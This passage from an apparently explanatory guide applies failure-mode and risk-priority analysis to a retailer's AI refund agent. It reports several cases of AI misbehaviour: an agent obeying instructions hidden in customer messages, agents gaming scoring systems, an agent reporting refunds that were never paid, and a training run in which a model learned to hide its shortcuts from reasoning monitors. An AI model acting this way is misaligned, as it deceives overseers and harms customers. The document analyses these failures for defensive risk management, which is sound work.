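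The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the team writes 30 claims and rewords each one ten times, rewordings of the same claim will tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With *m* = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. The same problem applies to Vaid's result for Claude Opus 5.5. No cheating in 84 runs gives a bound of 3.6%, but those runs typically came from 14 problems with six attempts at each, so the real uncertainty is greater.

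Testers also have to be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A test that checks only whether the agent paid the right amount can run 3,000 times without detecting F1, because the invented policy appears in the agent's reply, which the test doesn't check. Human review can also hide failures. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if a reviewer stops bad actions before they count, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent.

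### Why the bound fails against attackers

The failure rate in the rule of three is an average over the messages that the team sampled, but attackers choose which messages to send. Suppose one message in a million would make the agent obey a hidden instruction. Ordinary customers, who send 10,000 messages a day, would send it about once every 100 days. Someone who discovers that message can send it 50 times in an afternoon and succeed every time. The team's bound might be correct for ordinary customers, but as Kaur shows, finding no failures on one set of inputs doesn't limit the failure rate on another.

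Experiments confirm that attackers who adapt do better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that changed after each failure. The success rate of the strongest attack, averaged over several defences on a small open model, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Some defences that did well against the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

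The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate as if the attempts were independent. If each attempt in the screen tests of Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would be almost certain to succeed. The actual figure was 78.6%, which suggests that attempts almost always failed against some targets and succeeded quickly against others. For the same reason, Kaur counts a campaign of attempts that build on each other as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages.

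An attack can fail because it is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tried a program that improves its attacks by learning from partial successes. For most configurations, the program never had any success to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same attack on a system known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the refund agent is very little evidence that the agent is robust.

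*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no statistical test can by itself protect against an attacker who does nothing unusual until an assessment is over and then acts. Continued monitoring can help, as can limiting what an attacker can do after the assessment. For F3, the retailer should therefore record the strongest attack it tried and what the attacker knew, and rely on limits in the payments tool rather than on a statistical bound.

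### Recording conflicting and missing evidence

A well-known precedent for F1 is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its website chatbot when buying his ticket. The chatbot had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The case is strong evidence that a customer can lose money by relying on a false statement of policy and that the company may have to pay. The decision doesn't explain how the chatbot worked, so it can't be used to establish what caused the false statement, and a single case can't be used to estimate how often this failure happens.

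The evidence for F3 conflicts, even for one model. Besides the two VentureBeat results, Willison (2026) describes a test in which people emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. This is probably the closest of the three to the refund agent's situation, since the refund agent also reads messages from strangers. But the tested agent had explicit rules against obeying emails, and the attempts weren't a random sample, so an upper bound of 3/6,000 on the success rate would be meaningless. Newer models may do better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, though that is a ranking and not a rate.

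An average of these results would not describe any actual system. The register should list each result with its conditions, give the most likely reason for the difference, and name the test that would show which result applies to this agent.

The evidence for F5, by contrast, is too general. NIST's 2024 profile supports the view that AI systems can perform worse in some languages, but it doesn't show that refund agents refuse valid claims more often when they are written in second-language English. A good BBQ score wouldn't show whether they do, because BBQ doesn't test refund decisions.

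| No. | Can it happen? | Rate | Mechanism | Harm | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Yes: *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | None found | Unknown in that case | One passenger lost money and the airline had to pay | Check the rules stated in a sample of replies |
| F3 | Yes: VentureBeat, screen tests | Conflicting: 0 in 200 for coding, 78.6% by the 200th attempt for screen use, 0 in 6,000 for email | Planted text acts as an instruction | Disclosure of private files, in the GitHub case that Doshi and colleagues cite | Attack a copy of the agent, with a positive control |
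| F5 | In general: NIST's profile. For refunds: none found | None found | None found | None found | Submit the same claims in native and second-language English |

The team should write "none found" only if somebody has looked, and each such entry needs the date and the places searched. Three other situations need different wording: nobody has looked yet, somebody tested and saw no failures in a stated number of trials, or a source reports a 0% failure rate without giving the number of trials. The rule of three applies only to the second situation, and only if the trials were independent and representative.

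An absence of complaints needs similar care. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report that they had no burglary with one where only 10% report at all. Having no reported burglaries is much stronger evidence of a low burglary rate in the first city. Few customers will report an F1 failure, because most won't check the agent's answer against the policy. F5 may produce no complaints at all, because a customer who is unfairly refused can't see how the agent treated the same claim written in better English.

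## Scoring severity, occurrence and detection

A failure register can have hundreds of rows, too many to work on at once. FMEA teams rate each row for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, to decide which to work on first. The ratings are less exact than they look, so users need to know which comparisons between them are valid.

### The three ratings

**Severity** is how bad the effect is. If a failure has several effects, the team rates the most serious one, according to *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021). **Occurrence** is how often the failure is likely to happen. Strictly, it applies to the cause, so each mechanism has its own row in the register. To keep the example short, this section gives each of the refund agent's failure modes one set of ratings for all its mechanisms.

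The **detection** score is higher when existing checks are more likely to miss the failure. People often get this backwards. Touzet and colleagues describe the detection of a deceptive AI as "extremely low", meaning that it is unlikely to be noticed, which would score 9 or 10 on the usual scale. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, reverses the scale in one sentence but uses it correctly in his worked examples. Naming the column "difficulty of detection" would avoid most of the confusion.

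A rating also needs an anchor, meaning a written description of what each number stands for. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) offers sample anchors for AI on a five-point scale. Likelihood runs from under 1% to over 90%, and severity from a mild inconvenience to a death or more than $10 million in damage. These would be of little use to the retailer. A $140 double payment is close to the bottom of that severity scale and almost certain to happen in any given month, so F4 would share a corner of the chart with most of the other failures. The retailer needs anchors that fit its own range of losses:

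| Rating | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Customers hardly notice | Less than once a year | A program stops every case before it has an effect |
| 3–4 | A small loss that is easy to put right | Up to 10 cases a month | A routine check finds most cases within a week |
| 5–6 | A customer relies on a false statement or goes without money owed | 10 to 100 cases a month | Staff learn of it mainly from complaints |
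| 7–8 | Private data reaches a stranger, or a whole group gets worse treatment | 100 to 1,000 cases a month | Somebody has to read the trace closely |
| 9–10 | Serious injury, or losses that threaten the business | More than 1,000 cases a month | Each case looks normal, and only a special test reveals the failure |

### The refund agent's scores

Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN). For F5 it is 8 × 5 × 9 = 360. All the scores and counts here are illustrative.

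| No. | Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN | Basis for the occurrence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | Refuses valid claims more often in second-language English | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 | A guess, since nobody has run the test |
| F1 | Invents a refund policy | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 | A guess, since nobody has counted |
| F6 | Reports a refund that was never paid | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 | About 60 cases in a month |
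| F3 | Obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 | A guess, with no known successful attack |
| F4 | Pays twice after a timeout | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 | 30 cases in a month |
| F2 | Refunds the wrong order | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 | Nine cases in a month |

The day the team examined earlier had three payments on the wrong order, but the whole month had only nine, so that day was unusual. F2 and F4 get low detection scores because routine checks find them. The warehouse notices a returned coat with no closed case, and the accounts department notices two identical payments. F6 passes the warehouse's check because the agent has already closed the case as paid.

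The occurrence score of 5 for F5 is the least satisfactory number in the table. F5 is a difference between two groups of customers, so it has no single event to count. The 5 means that the team doesn't know whether the difference exists. In the earlier illustration, the agent wrongly refused 40 claims a day in second-language English, or about 1,200 a month. If a test confirmed that rate, occurrence would be at least 9 and the RPN at least 648.

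### What is wrong with the product

Severity, occurrence and detection ratings are ranks, which can be compared as higher or lower but not added or multiplied, according to a classification by Stevens that Krisper (2021) uses in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. For example, a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but the scale's anchors don't define it as twice as bad.

The ranking can't be a measurement of risk, because it depends on how somebody numbered the severity steps. Suppose the retailer keeps its severity descriptions in the same order but renumbers the failures now at 7 and 8 as 9 and 10. The agent hasn't changed, and the six modes are still in the same order of severity, but F3 now scores 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 and moves from fourth place to second.

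The product also has gaps and ties. The 1,000 combinations of ratings give only 120 distinct RPNs, as *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) points out, and none of them lies between 901 and 999. The score of 180 that F1 and F6 share can come from 21 combinations, with severities from 2 to 10. In a more alarming tie from Quality Digest, ratings of 10, 8, 3 and of 3, 8, 10 both give 240, but the first failure can kill the customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. An older practice in the car industry was to address any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. That is a sensible fix, but it wouldn't affect the refund agent, which has no failure mode with a severity above 8.

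Small uncertainties in a rating also affect some scores more than others. Raising occurrence by one point adds severity times detection to the RPN, which is 12 for F2 but 56 for F3. That increase takes F3 from 168 to 224 and from fourth place to second. F3's occurrence rating is a guess about how many customers will try to trick the agent, so its place in the ranking depends on the number the team knows least about.

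The severity and detection ratings also have problems. Krisper objects that the severity scale ranks quite different effects, from annoyance to danger, in a single order. For the retailer, somebody has to decide that disclosing a customer's address is worse than losing $200. That is a value judgement, and the 7 in the table doesn't show who made it or why. Krisper also asks whether a hazard is any less severe because people can detect it. The answer depends on when they detect it. A program that catches a second payment order before any money moves prevents the loss, whereas the accounts department finds the duplicate a week later and has to ask the customer for $140 back. The team should therefore write down which effect a check must precede to get a low detection score.

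Some companies require action on every RPN above a fixed threshold, which Barsalou advises against. With a threshold of 170, the retailer would have to act on F1 and F6 but could ignore F3. Someone could also avoid work on F1 by lowering one of its ratings by just one point.

### Action Priority

The car industry's main answer was Action Priority, introduced in a 2019 joint handbook from the US and German industry associations. Both AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* and VDA QMC (2023) describe it as the replacement for the RPN. The team keeps the three ratings but looks up their combination in a table, which gives High, Medium or Low. These are priorities for action, not levels of risk. Severity has the most influence on the result, then occurrence, then detection. A High requires either an action or a documented reason why the existing controls are enough. A Medium should have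 one or the other, and action is optional for a Low.

Barsalou condenses the tables into a single grid. Here are the refund agent's results, along with severity times occurrence, which Barsalou gives as a simple measure of criticality:

| No. | RPN | Severity × occurrence | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | 360 | 40 | High |
| F1 | 180 | 30 | Low |
| F6 | 180 | 30 | Medium |
| F3 | 168 | 21 | Medium |
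| F4 | 72 | 24 | Medium |
| F2 | 48 | 16 | Low |

Action Priority ranks F6 and F4 above F1, although F1 is more severe and "severity first" would suggest the opposite order. The grid treats severities from 4 to 6 as one band, so F1's higher severity doesn't raise its priority, and its occurrence of 5 is just below the band that starts at 6. Whether anyone has to act on F1 therefore depends on a guess about how often the agent invents a policy. Similarly, one more point of occurrence would raise F3 from Medium to High.

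The table is also based on the car industry's definitions of each score, in which a severity of 10 can mean a threat to life. The retailer wrote its own definitions, and nobody has checked whether a 7 on its scale calls for the same response as a 7 on a carmaker's.

Barsalou tested how much work the method would save by generating 10,000 random sets of ratings. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, but only 3,199 had a High priority. Acting only on the Highs would therefore mean about 38% fewer actions than using an RPN threshold of 100, while acting on Highs and Mediums would save nothing. Real registers don't contain random ratings, so the actual saving will depend on the product. It may matter more that 249 of the Highs had an RPN below 100, so a team using that threshold would have ignored them.

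### Criticality and risk matrices

FMECA's criticality usually combines severity and probability and leaves out detection, so a serious failure doesn't look minor just because somebody would notice it. But for the refund agent, this ranks F3 below F4, even though F3 is harder to detect. A successful attacker has no reason to complain and the payment looks ordinary, so the attack could continue for months, whereas the accounts department finds a double payment within a week. Another drawback is that criticality still multiplies ranks.

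A risk matrix presents the same two ratings as a grid of coloured cells, with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) notes in their favour that matrices are easy to understand, prompt good discussions and bring some consistency to decisions. They are also very widely used, and a director who doesn't read the register may well look at a coloured chart.

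One cell of a risk matrix can contain very different risks. *QuantTM* (2024) describes an experiment in which an expert rated threats to a company on a three-by-three matrix. The expert gave "high" severity to both ransomware and an attack that floods a website with traffic, although one of them might directly cost only a few thousand Swiss francs.

Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks, rated with a matrix from a US military standard. One leak loses an ounce five times an hour, and the other loses ten pounds once a week. The matrix classes both leaks as frequent, but it classes a one-ounce spill as negligible, so it rates the first leak a medium risk and the second a high one. Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

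The best-known critic of matrices is Anthony Cox. As Krisper reports, Cox showed that they can do worse than random choice, especially when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Refund errors could easily follow this pattern. Suppose a matrix has only two levels on each side, with the boundaries at 50 cases a month and $100 a case:

| Failure | Cases a month | Loss per case | Rating | Actual monthly loss |
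|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $90 | Low frequency, low severity: low | $3,600 |
| B | 60 | $20 | High frequency, low severity: medium | $1,200 |
| C | 8 | $150 | Low frequency, high severity: medium | $1,200 |

A manager who followed the colours would deal with B and C before A, although A costs three times as much as either, and would do better on average by choosing at random.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) partly defends the use of matrices, with weather forecasts as its example. It presents a way of issuing warnings from a matrix that is consistent with decision theory, and a score for judging those warnings afterwards. However, the matrix has to be an adequate model of the risk, and the method is incompatible with multiplying certainty by severity, so it doesn't justify the way most companies use matrices.

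### Estimating the loss directly

The remaining alternative is to drop the ranks and estimate how often each failure happens and what it costs. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the standard formula for total risk per year:

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is how many times a year event *i* happens, *c*ᵢ is the consequence each time, and the sum covers every possible event. Unlike the RPN, the result has a unit, such as dollars a year.

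The refund agent's failure F4 happens 30 times a month and costs about $140 each time, or about $4,200 a month. F2 happens nine times a month and costs $360 in total if the typical overpayment is $40, as with the two coats. F4 therefore costs nearly twelve times as much as F2, although its RPN is only one and a half times as high.

The calculation should include customers' losses as well as the retailer's. When the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the retailer keeps the money, so an analyst who counted only the retailer's losses would conclude that F5 is profitable and rank it last. If the agent wrongly refuses 1,200 claims a month worth an average of $100 each, customers lose $120,000, far more than F4 costs anybody. That figure still leaves out the unfairness of one group bearing the loss.

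Gutfraind and Bier doubt that the formula is practical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong and attackers adapt to whatever the company does. This applies most clearly to F3, where a count of zero last month is weak evidence about next month.

Touzet and colleagues nevertheless favour quantifying where possible, partly because estimates can include their own uncertainty. They suggest asking a varied panel of experts who have practised estimating probabilities, then running a simulation that draws from a range of values for each input. For F1, the retailer might estimate between 10 and 1,000 invented rules a month, at an average cost of $1 to $50 each, since most customers won't act on them. The monthly total could then be anything from $10 to $50,000. That range is too wide for ranking F1, but the team can see from it that counting invented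 rules is worth a few days' work, which they couldn't see from an occurrence score of 5. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, so the retailer should keep the range in the register and not just its midpoint.

### When the RPN is good enough

Most rows in a new register have no usable count, and estimating losses for hundreds of them would take longer than repairing the easy ones. There is thus a reasonable case for keeping the RPN as a rough sorting aid, provided the team knows how rough it is. A simple check is to ask what would happen if every rating were off by one point in either direction:

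| No. | All ratings one lower | RPN | All ratings one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | 224 | 360 | 540 |
| F1 | 100 | 180 | 294 |
| F6 | 100 | 180 | 294 |
| F3 | 84 | 168 | 288 |
| F4 | 30 | 72 | 140 |
| F2 | 18 | 48 | 100 |

F5 would still rank above F4 and F2 if the team had scored F5 a point too high and the other two a point too low. No other pair in the table keeps its ranking under errors of that size. The RPN therefore supports working on F5 before double payments and wrong orders, but the ranking of F1, F6 and F3 is arbitrary.

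Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) use the RPN with similar caution in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*. They had experts score 44 failure modes in proton therapy, a radiation treatment for cancer, first without patient-specific checks and then with each of three kinds. Checks based on the machine's log files lowered the total risk score by 40.3%, measurements by 34.7% and a second dose calculation by 8.5%. Emert and colleagues list the RPN's flaws, including arithmetic on ranks and poor reproducibility, and state that their percentages are not estimates of clinical risk. They use the scores to compare the same failure modes under different checks, which requires less of the scores than comparing different failures with each other.

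The retailer could do the same for a repair. If the payments tool refuses repeated orders, only two of the month's 30 double payments remain. Occurrence falls from 6 to 3 and the RPN from 72 to 36. The RPN moves in the right direction, but it only halves, while the number of double payments falls by 93%.

### Why an AI system's ratings change

A model update can affect every case overnight, so an occurrence rating can be out of date the day the supplier releases a new version. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan of how often agents take a shortcut that fools the scoring system instead of doing the job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so neither figure is a forecast for refunds. But two current models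 can evidently belong at opposite ends of the occurrence scale, so an occurrence rating, like a published failure rate, should include the model's version.

The occurrence rating also depends on how much the system is used. The retailer's anchors count cases per month, so if returns triple after Christmas, F2 goes from 9 cases to 27 and moves up a band without the agent getting worse. Anchors based on the share of cases would avoid this, but they would not show that three times as many customers are affected. The register can record both the count and the share.

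Severity grows with the agent's permissions. At present, an attacker who succeeds with F3 can get at most $200 per payment or some private data. If the retailer let the agent change a customer's delivery address and reset her password, the attacker could use the same hidden instruction to take over her whole account. The severity score of 7 would then be too low, even though the model and the attack were the same. The OCC similarly suggests that banks classify AI by the consequences of failure.

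A single severity rating can also understate the harm when many failures happen at once. One double payment has a severity of 4. But if a network fault blocked confirmations for an evening and the agent paid 2,000 refunds twice, the retailer would lose about $280,000 at $140 each, and customer service would have to talk to 2,000 customers. The team can give the large-scale failure its own row, with a higher severity and a lower occurrence.

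### When a failure becomes harder to see

Changes in detection are the most troublesome, because a failure that becomes harder to detect can look like one that has become rarer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) discusses a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

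*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results of a training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible during training, such language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to other systems.

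Scoring this failure by counting mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have justified a lower occurrence rating, because mentions fell by 61%, even though shortcuts had become more frequent and harder to detect. Roughly, if the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, about 11 were silent. If the 26% reflects the rise in the number of shortcuts, a period of the same length at the end would have 126, of which about 46 were silent. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would miss about four times as many.

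The retailer doesn't train its model, but it could make the same mistake through its instructions. Suppose the agent sometimes writes in its notes that it found no exact match and used the closest order. Staff use alerts on that phrase to find cases of F2. A manager tired of the alerts then tells the agent to write shorter, more confident notes. The alerts stop and the register shows an improvement, but the agent may be refunding just as many wrong orders. Before lowering an occurrence rating, the team should check for the failure without relying on the agent's own account. For F2, that means comparing the returned item with the refunded one.

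### Agreement between scorers

No published study seems to have measured whether two teams would give the same severity, occurrence and detection ratings to a deployed AI agent's failures. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) note in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that FMEA relies heavily on expert judgement, is prone to subjectivity, and becomes more speculative for new technologies with no failure history. This doesn't give the retailer a measure of how much ratings would differ. The kappa figures for agent failures measure agreement on the type of failure, and teams that agree on what went wrong may still disagree on how bad it was.

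The retailer can measure how much its own scorers disagree. Three people score each row separately, so that the most senior person's number doesn't influence the others, and then compare scores. Suppose they give F1 severities of 3, 3 and 9. The average is 5, which matches nobody's judgment, and averaging ranks is no more justified than multiplying them. It is better to ask why the scores differ. Perhaps two people imagined a customer who isn't bothered by a wrong answer, while the third imagined one who takes the retailer to a tribunal, as in the Air Canada case. They are rating different effects, so they should agree on which one the row describes and score it again. If they still disagree, the register should show the range.

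The evidence so far suggests using language models to identify failures rather than to score their risk, although they could score hundreds of rows in minutes. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a testing system in which one model attacks an AI system and another judges whether it failed. The judge also rates matters such as severity and how widely the damage would spread, and a formula combines these ratings into a risk score. Other models that independently reviewed the judgements largely agreed on whether the system had failed, but the risk scores were less stable. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, and Zhang and colleagues recommend several judges or human review before making broad claims about safety.

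A model is therefore better suited to yes-or-no questions about single cases, such as whether a reply states a rule that isn't in the policy. If the model checks 3,000 replies and a person reviews the ones it flags and a sample of those it passes, the retailer can replace its guess about F1's occurrence with an estimate. The retailer's staff should still decide the severity, because that depends on which losses the retailer and its customers are willing to accept.

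## Choosing failure modes for detailed study

A detailed study of one failure mode can take weeks, because somebody has to collect cases, write test claims, run them on a copy of the agent and interpret the results. The retailer can perhaps do two such studies a year, and the risk priority numbers are a poor guide for choosing which two. A high score means that a failure looks bad, but the retailer might still learn nothing useful by studying it.

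### Repair or study

F4, the double payment, is the clearest example. It cost about $140 a day in the month the team examined. Suppose an unreliable network connection then raises the number of double payments to 20 a day at $150 each, so that F4 costs $3,000 a day. The team already knows the main mechanisms, and an engineer can make the payments tool refuse repeated orders for about $4,000. The repair pays for itself in less than two days. Even if the team had overestimated the loss tenfold, the repair would pay for itself within two weeks. No plausible finding would change what the retailer should do, so it should fix the tool and skip the study.

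*Application of healthcare failure mode and effect analysis* describes a similar choice about the packaging of surgical instruments. The hospital team stopped work on three checking failures that each scored 16 (severity 4 × incidence 4), because the hospital was going to eliminate the step where they occurred. This is reasonable as long as the planned change happens. If the retailer's repair is a month late, F4 costs another $90,000, so the repair needs an owner and a deadline.

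Nuclear safety researchers also separate importance from uncertainty. In its *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table* (2019), the Nuclear Energy Agency ranked the phenomena that can occur when a pool of spent nuclear fuel loses its cooling, and recommended further study of those that were both highly important and highly uncertain. F4 is important, but the retailer is no longer very uncertain about it.

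### A selection procedure

The team can choose in four steps:

1. Set aside every failure mode with an obvious fix, and fix it.
2. Keep every mode whose worst effect is intolerable, whatever its score.
3. Rank the rest by how far a study could change a decision.
4. Check that the chosen set covers different mechanisms and different groups of people.

A fix is obvious if the team has established the mechanism, the remedy costs less than a study would, and the remedy doesn't cause another failure. An existing control can also be a reason to set a mode aside. *Using healthcare failure mode and effect analysis* identified 70 failure modes in the care of women giving birth after an earlier caesarean. The healthcare team took forward 14 of the 15 that scored as very high risk. It left out the other, which concerned the senior obstetrician in charge, because a control already existed. The retailer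 should test such a control before relying on it.

The rule about intolerable effects ensures that rare but terrible failures are studied even when their risk score is low. *Where are my instruments?*, a hospital study of how surgical trays reach the operating room, selected hazards with a risk score of at least 10 or a severity of at least 4. A hazard with a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 1 would be selected despite scoring only 4. Touzet and colleagues found the same idea in all five industries they compared, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each industry combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else.

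The retailer's managers should define "intolerable" before they see the scores, or somebody may choose a definition that excludes an inconvenient failure. Here they choose two intolerable effects: a customer's address reaching someone who might hurt her, and unlawful discrimination. This keeps F3, the hidden instruction, and F5, the unequal refusals, in the detailed study. If a failure mode with an intolerable effect has an obvious fix, the retailer makes the fix immediately and then studies whether it works.

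For the remaining modes, the team writes down what it would do after each plausible result of a study. If it would do the same thing in every case, the study isn't worth doing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before developing it. F2, the refund on the wrong order, costs $360 a month and isn't worth studying by this test. Whatever the result, the retailer would make the agent ask which order the customer means when two fit.

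A low score alone shouldn't exclude a failure mode from detailed study. *Applying HFMEA to reduce the incidence of puerperal infection after cesarean section* checked whether modes that scored below 8 were a "single weakness" in the overall process. F1, the invented policy, deserves the same check. It rated Low under Action Priority, but nothing catches the agent's false statement before the customer relies on it.

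### What a study of F3 is worth

Value of information is an estimate of how much a decision would improve if the decision-maker knew more. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain it for public health in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, but the same calculation applies to refunds.

Suppose hidden instructions cause a wrong payment in either 0.01% or 1% of the agent's 10,000 daily cases, and the team considers the two rates equally likely. Even the lower rate, about 30 cases a month, is more than F3's occurrence score of 3 allows, but that score was a guess. Each wrong payment costs $150. For $2,000 a day, the retailer can buy a screening service that checks every payment against the policy without reading the customer's message. Assume for now that the service eliminates the loss.

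| True rate | Daily loss without the service | Daily cost with it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $150 | $2,000 | Do without |
| 1% | $15,000 | $2,000 | Buy |

The expected daily loss without the service is the average of $150 and $15,000, or $7,575. This is more than $2,000, so the retailer should buy the service now, before any study. Waiting would cost an expected $5,575 a day.

If the team knew the true rate, it would pay $2,000 when the rate was high and accept the $150 loss when it was low. The expected cost would be the average of these, $1,075, so knowing the rate is worth $2,000 − $1,075 = $925 a day. All of this gain comes from the chance that the retailer could safely cancel the service.

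No real study provides perfect knowledge, so $925 is an upper limit. The expected value of sample information is the gain from one particular study, and Jackson and colleagues consider a study cost-effective if this exceeds its cost. Suppose the team reads randomly chosen past cases and looks for payments that followed a planted instruction:

| Cases read | Best use of the result | Value per day |
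|---|---|---|
| 100 | Keep the service whatever the result | $0 |
| 300 | Cancel it if there are no such payments | $579 |
| 1,000 | Cancel it if there is at most one | $918 |

Reading 100 cases is worthless here because even a clean result wouldn't change the retailer's decision. There would still be a 27% chance that the rate was 1%, and the expected loss without the service would be about $4,160 a day, so the retailer would keep the service anyway.

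The table depends on there being only two possible rates. In reality the rate could be 0.2%, and then 300 clean cases would be quite likely even though the service was worth having. The safer approach is to work from the break-even rate, at which the loss equals the price of the service:

2,000 / (10,000 × 150) = 0.13%

Ruling out a rate that high takes about 3 / 0.00133 = 2,250 cases with no failures, by the rule of three. Reading them costs about $7,500 at five minutes per case and $40 an hour. If the study were worth the full $925 a day, it would pay for itself in just over eight days.

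The value also depends on what the team believed beforehand. If it had thought the high rate was 90% likely, perfect knowledge would be worth only $185 a day, because the retailer would almost certainly keep the service. Perfect knowledge is worth the most, about $1,620 a day, when the chance of the high rate is about 12%, because buying and not buying then have nearly the same expected cost. The benefit lasts only as long as the result stays valid. If the supplier releases a new model every 60 days, perfect knowledge is worth at most $55,500 per release.

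The estimate has two more serious limits. Past cases show how often attacks succeed now, but the rule of three doesn't account for someone discovering a working message next week. If the retailer cancels the service, it should at least limit how much the agent can refund to one customer in a day. The $150 per case also covers only financial losses. The screening service checks payments, so it wouldn't stop the agent from telling a stranger where a customer lives. F3 stays on the list because of that risk, even if the payment losses turn out to be tiny.

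### Why F5 is on the list

The same calculation would be badly wrong for F5. F5 is a separate failure because the refusals fall unevenly, but the sum would be the same if they fell evenly on everybody, even with customers' losses included.

Jackson and colleagues assume that a decision-maker can convert all relevant outcomes into one measure, or into two that can be traded against each other. They recognise that some goals, such as equity and legal limits, may be impossible to put on a common scale. The retailer could invent a price for unfairness, say $50 per wrongly refused customer, but the result would then depend mostly on that figure.

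Legal duties limit this choice. Many countries forbid companies to treat customers worse because of their national origin, and a court might accept that refusing people who write imperfect English has that effect. The retailer needs a lawyer's advice on whether this applies to it. If it does, the retailer can't defend the practice by showing that it saves money. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) sets a similar limit on approving AI projects, in that no projected gain can offset a failed risk check.

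These reasons make F5 important, but the retailer should study it rather than repair it because nobody knows whether this agent has the problem, and the remedy would take a lot of staff time. Reviewing some 4,000 refusals a day at three minutes each would take 200 hours a day. A test could show that this review is unnecessary, or that staff need to review only one kind of claim.

The retailer is also unlikely to find the answer in existing research. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found only five that dealt with well-documented problems that safety testing tends to ignore, such as unequal harm to vulnerable groups.

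### The refund agent's final selection

| No. | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Count, then decide | Nobody knows how often the agent invents a rule, and checking 3,000 replies takes days rather than weeks |
| F2 | Repair | The agent must ask when two orders fit |
| F3 | Buy the screening service now, and study | Intolerable worst effect, and a study could save up to $925 a day |
| F4 | Repair | The payments tool must refuse repeated orders |
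| F5 | Study | Possible discrimination, no test yet and no cheap remedy |
| F6 | Repair | The agent must not announce a payment until the tool confirms it |

The two studies cover different mechanisms, since F3 involves a dishonest customer and F5 an honest one. Neither study covers faults in the tools, but the repairs to F4 and F6 address those. The mechanism behind a few double payments is still unknown, and comparing the tool's records with the bank's is a small enough job to do alongside the repair.

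In the check on affected groups, the team finds that it has overlooked customers who dictate their messages because they can't type easily. Speech software leaves out punctuation and produces odd word choices, so the agent might misread these messages for the same reasons that it misreads second-language English. The team therefore adds a dictated version of each claim to the F5 study, which takes little extra work because the claims already exist.

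### How others have chosen

Published selections of failure modes differ most in how they treat a serious risk that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set five criteria for the dangerous capabilities the company would track most closely. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

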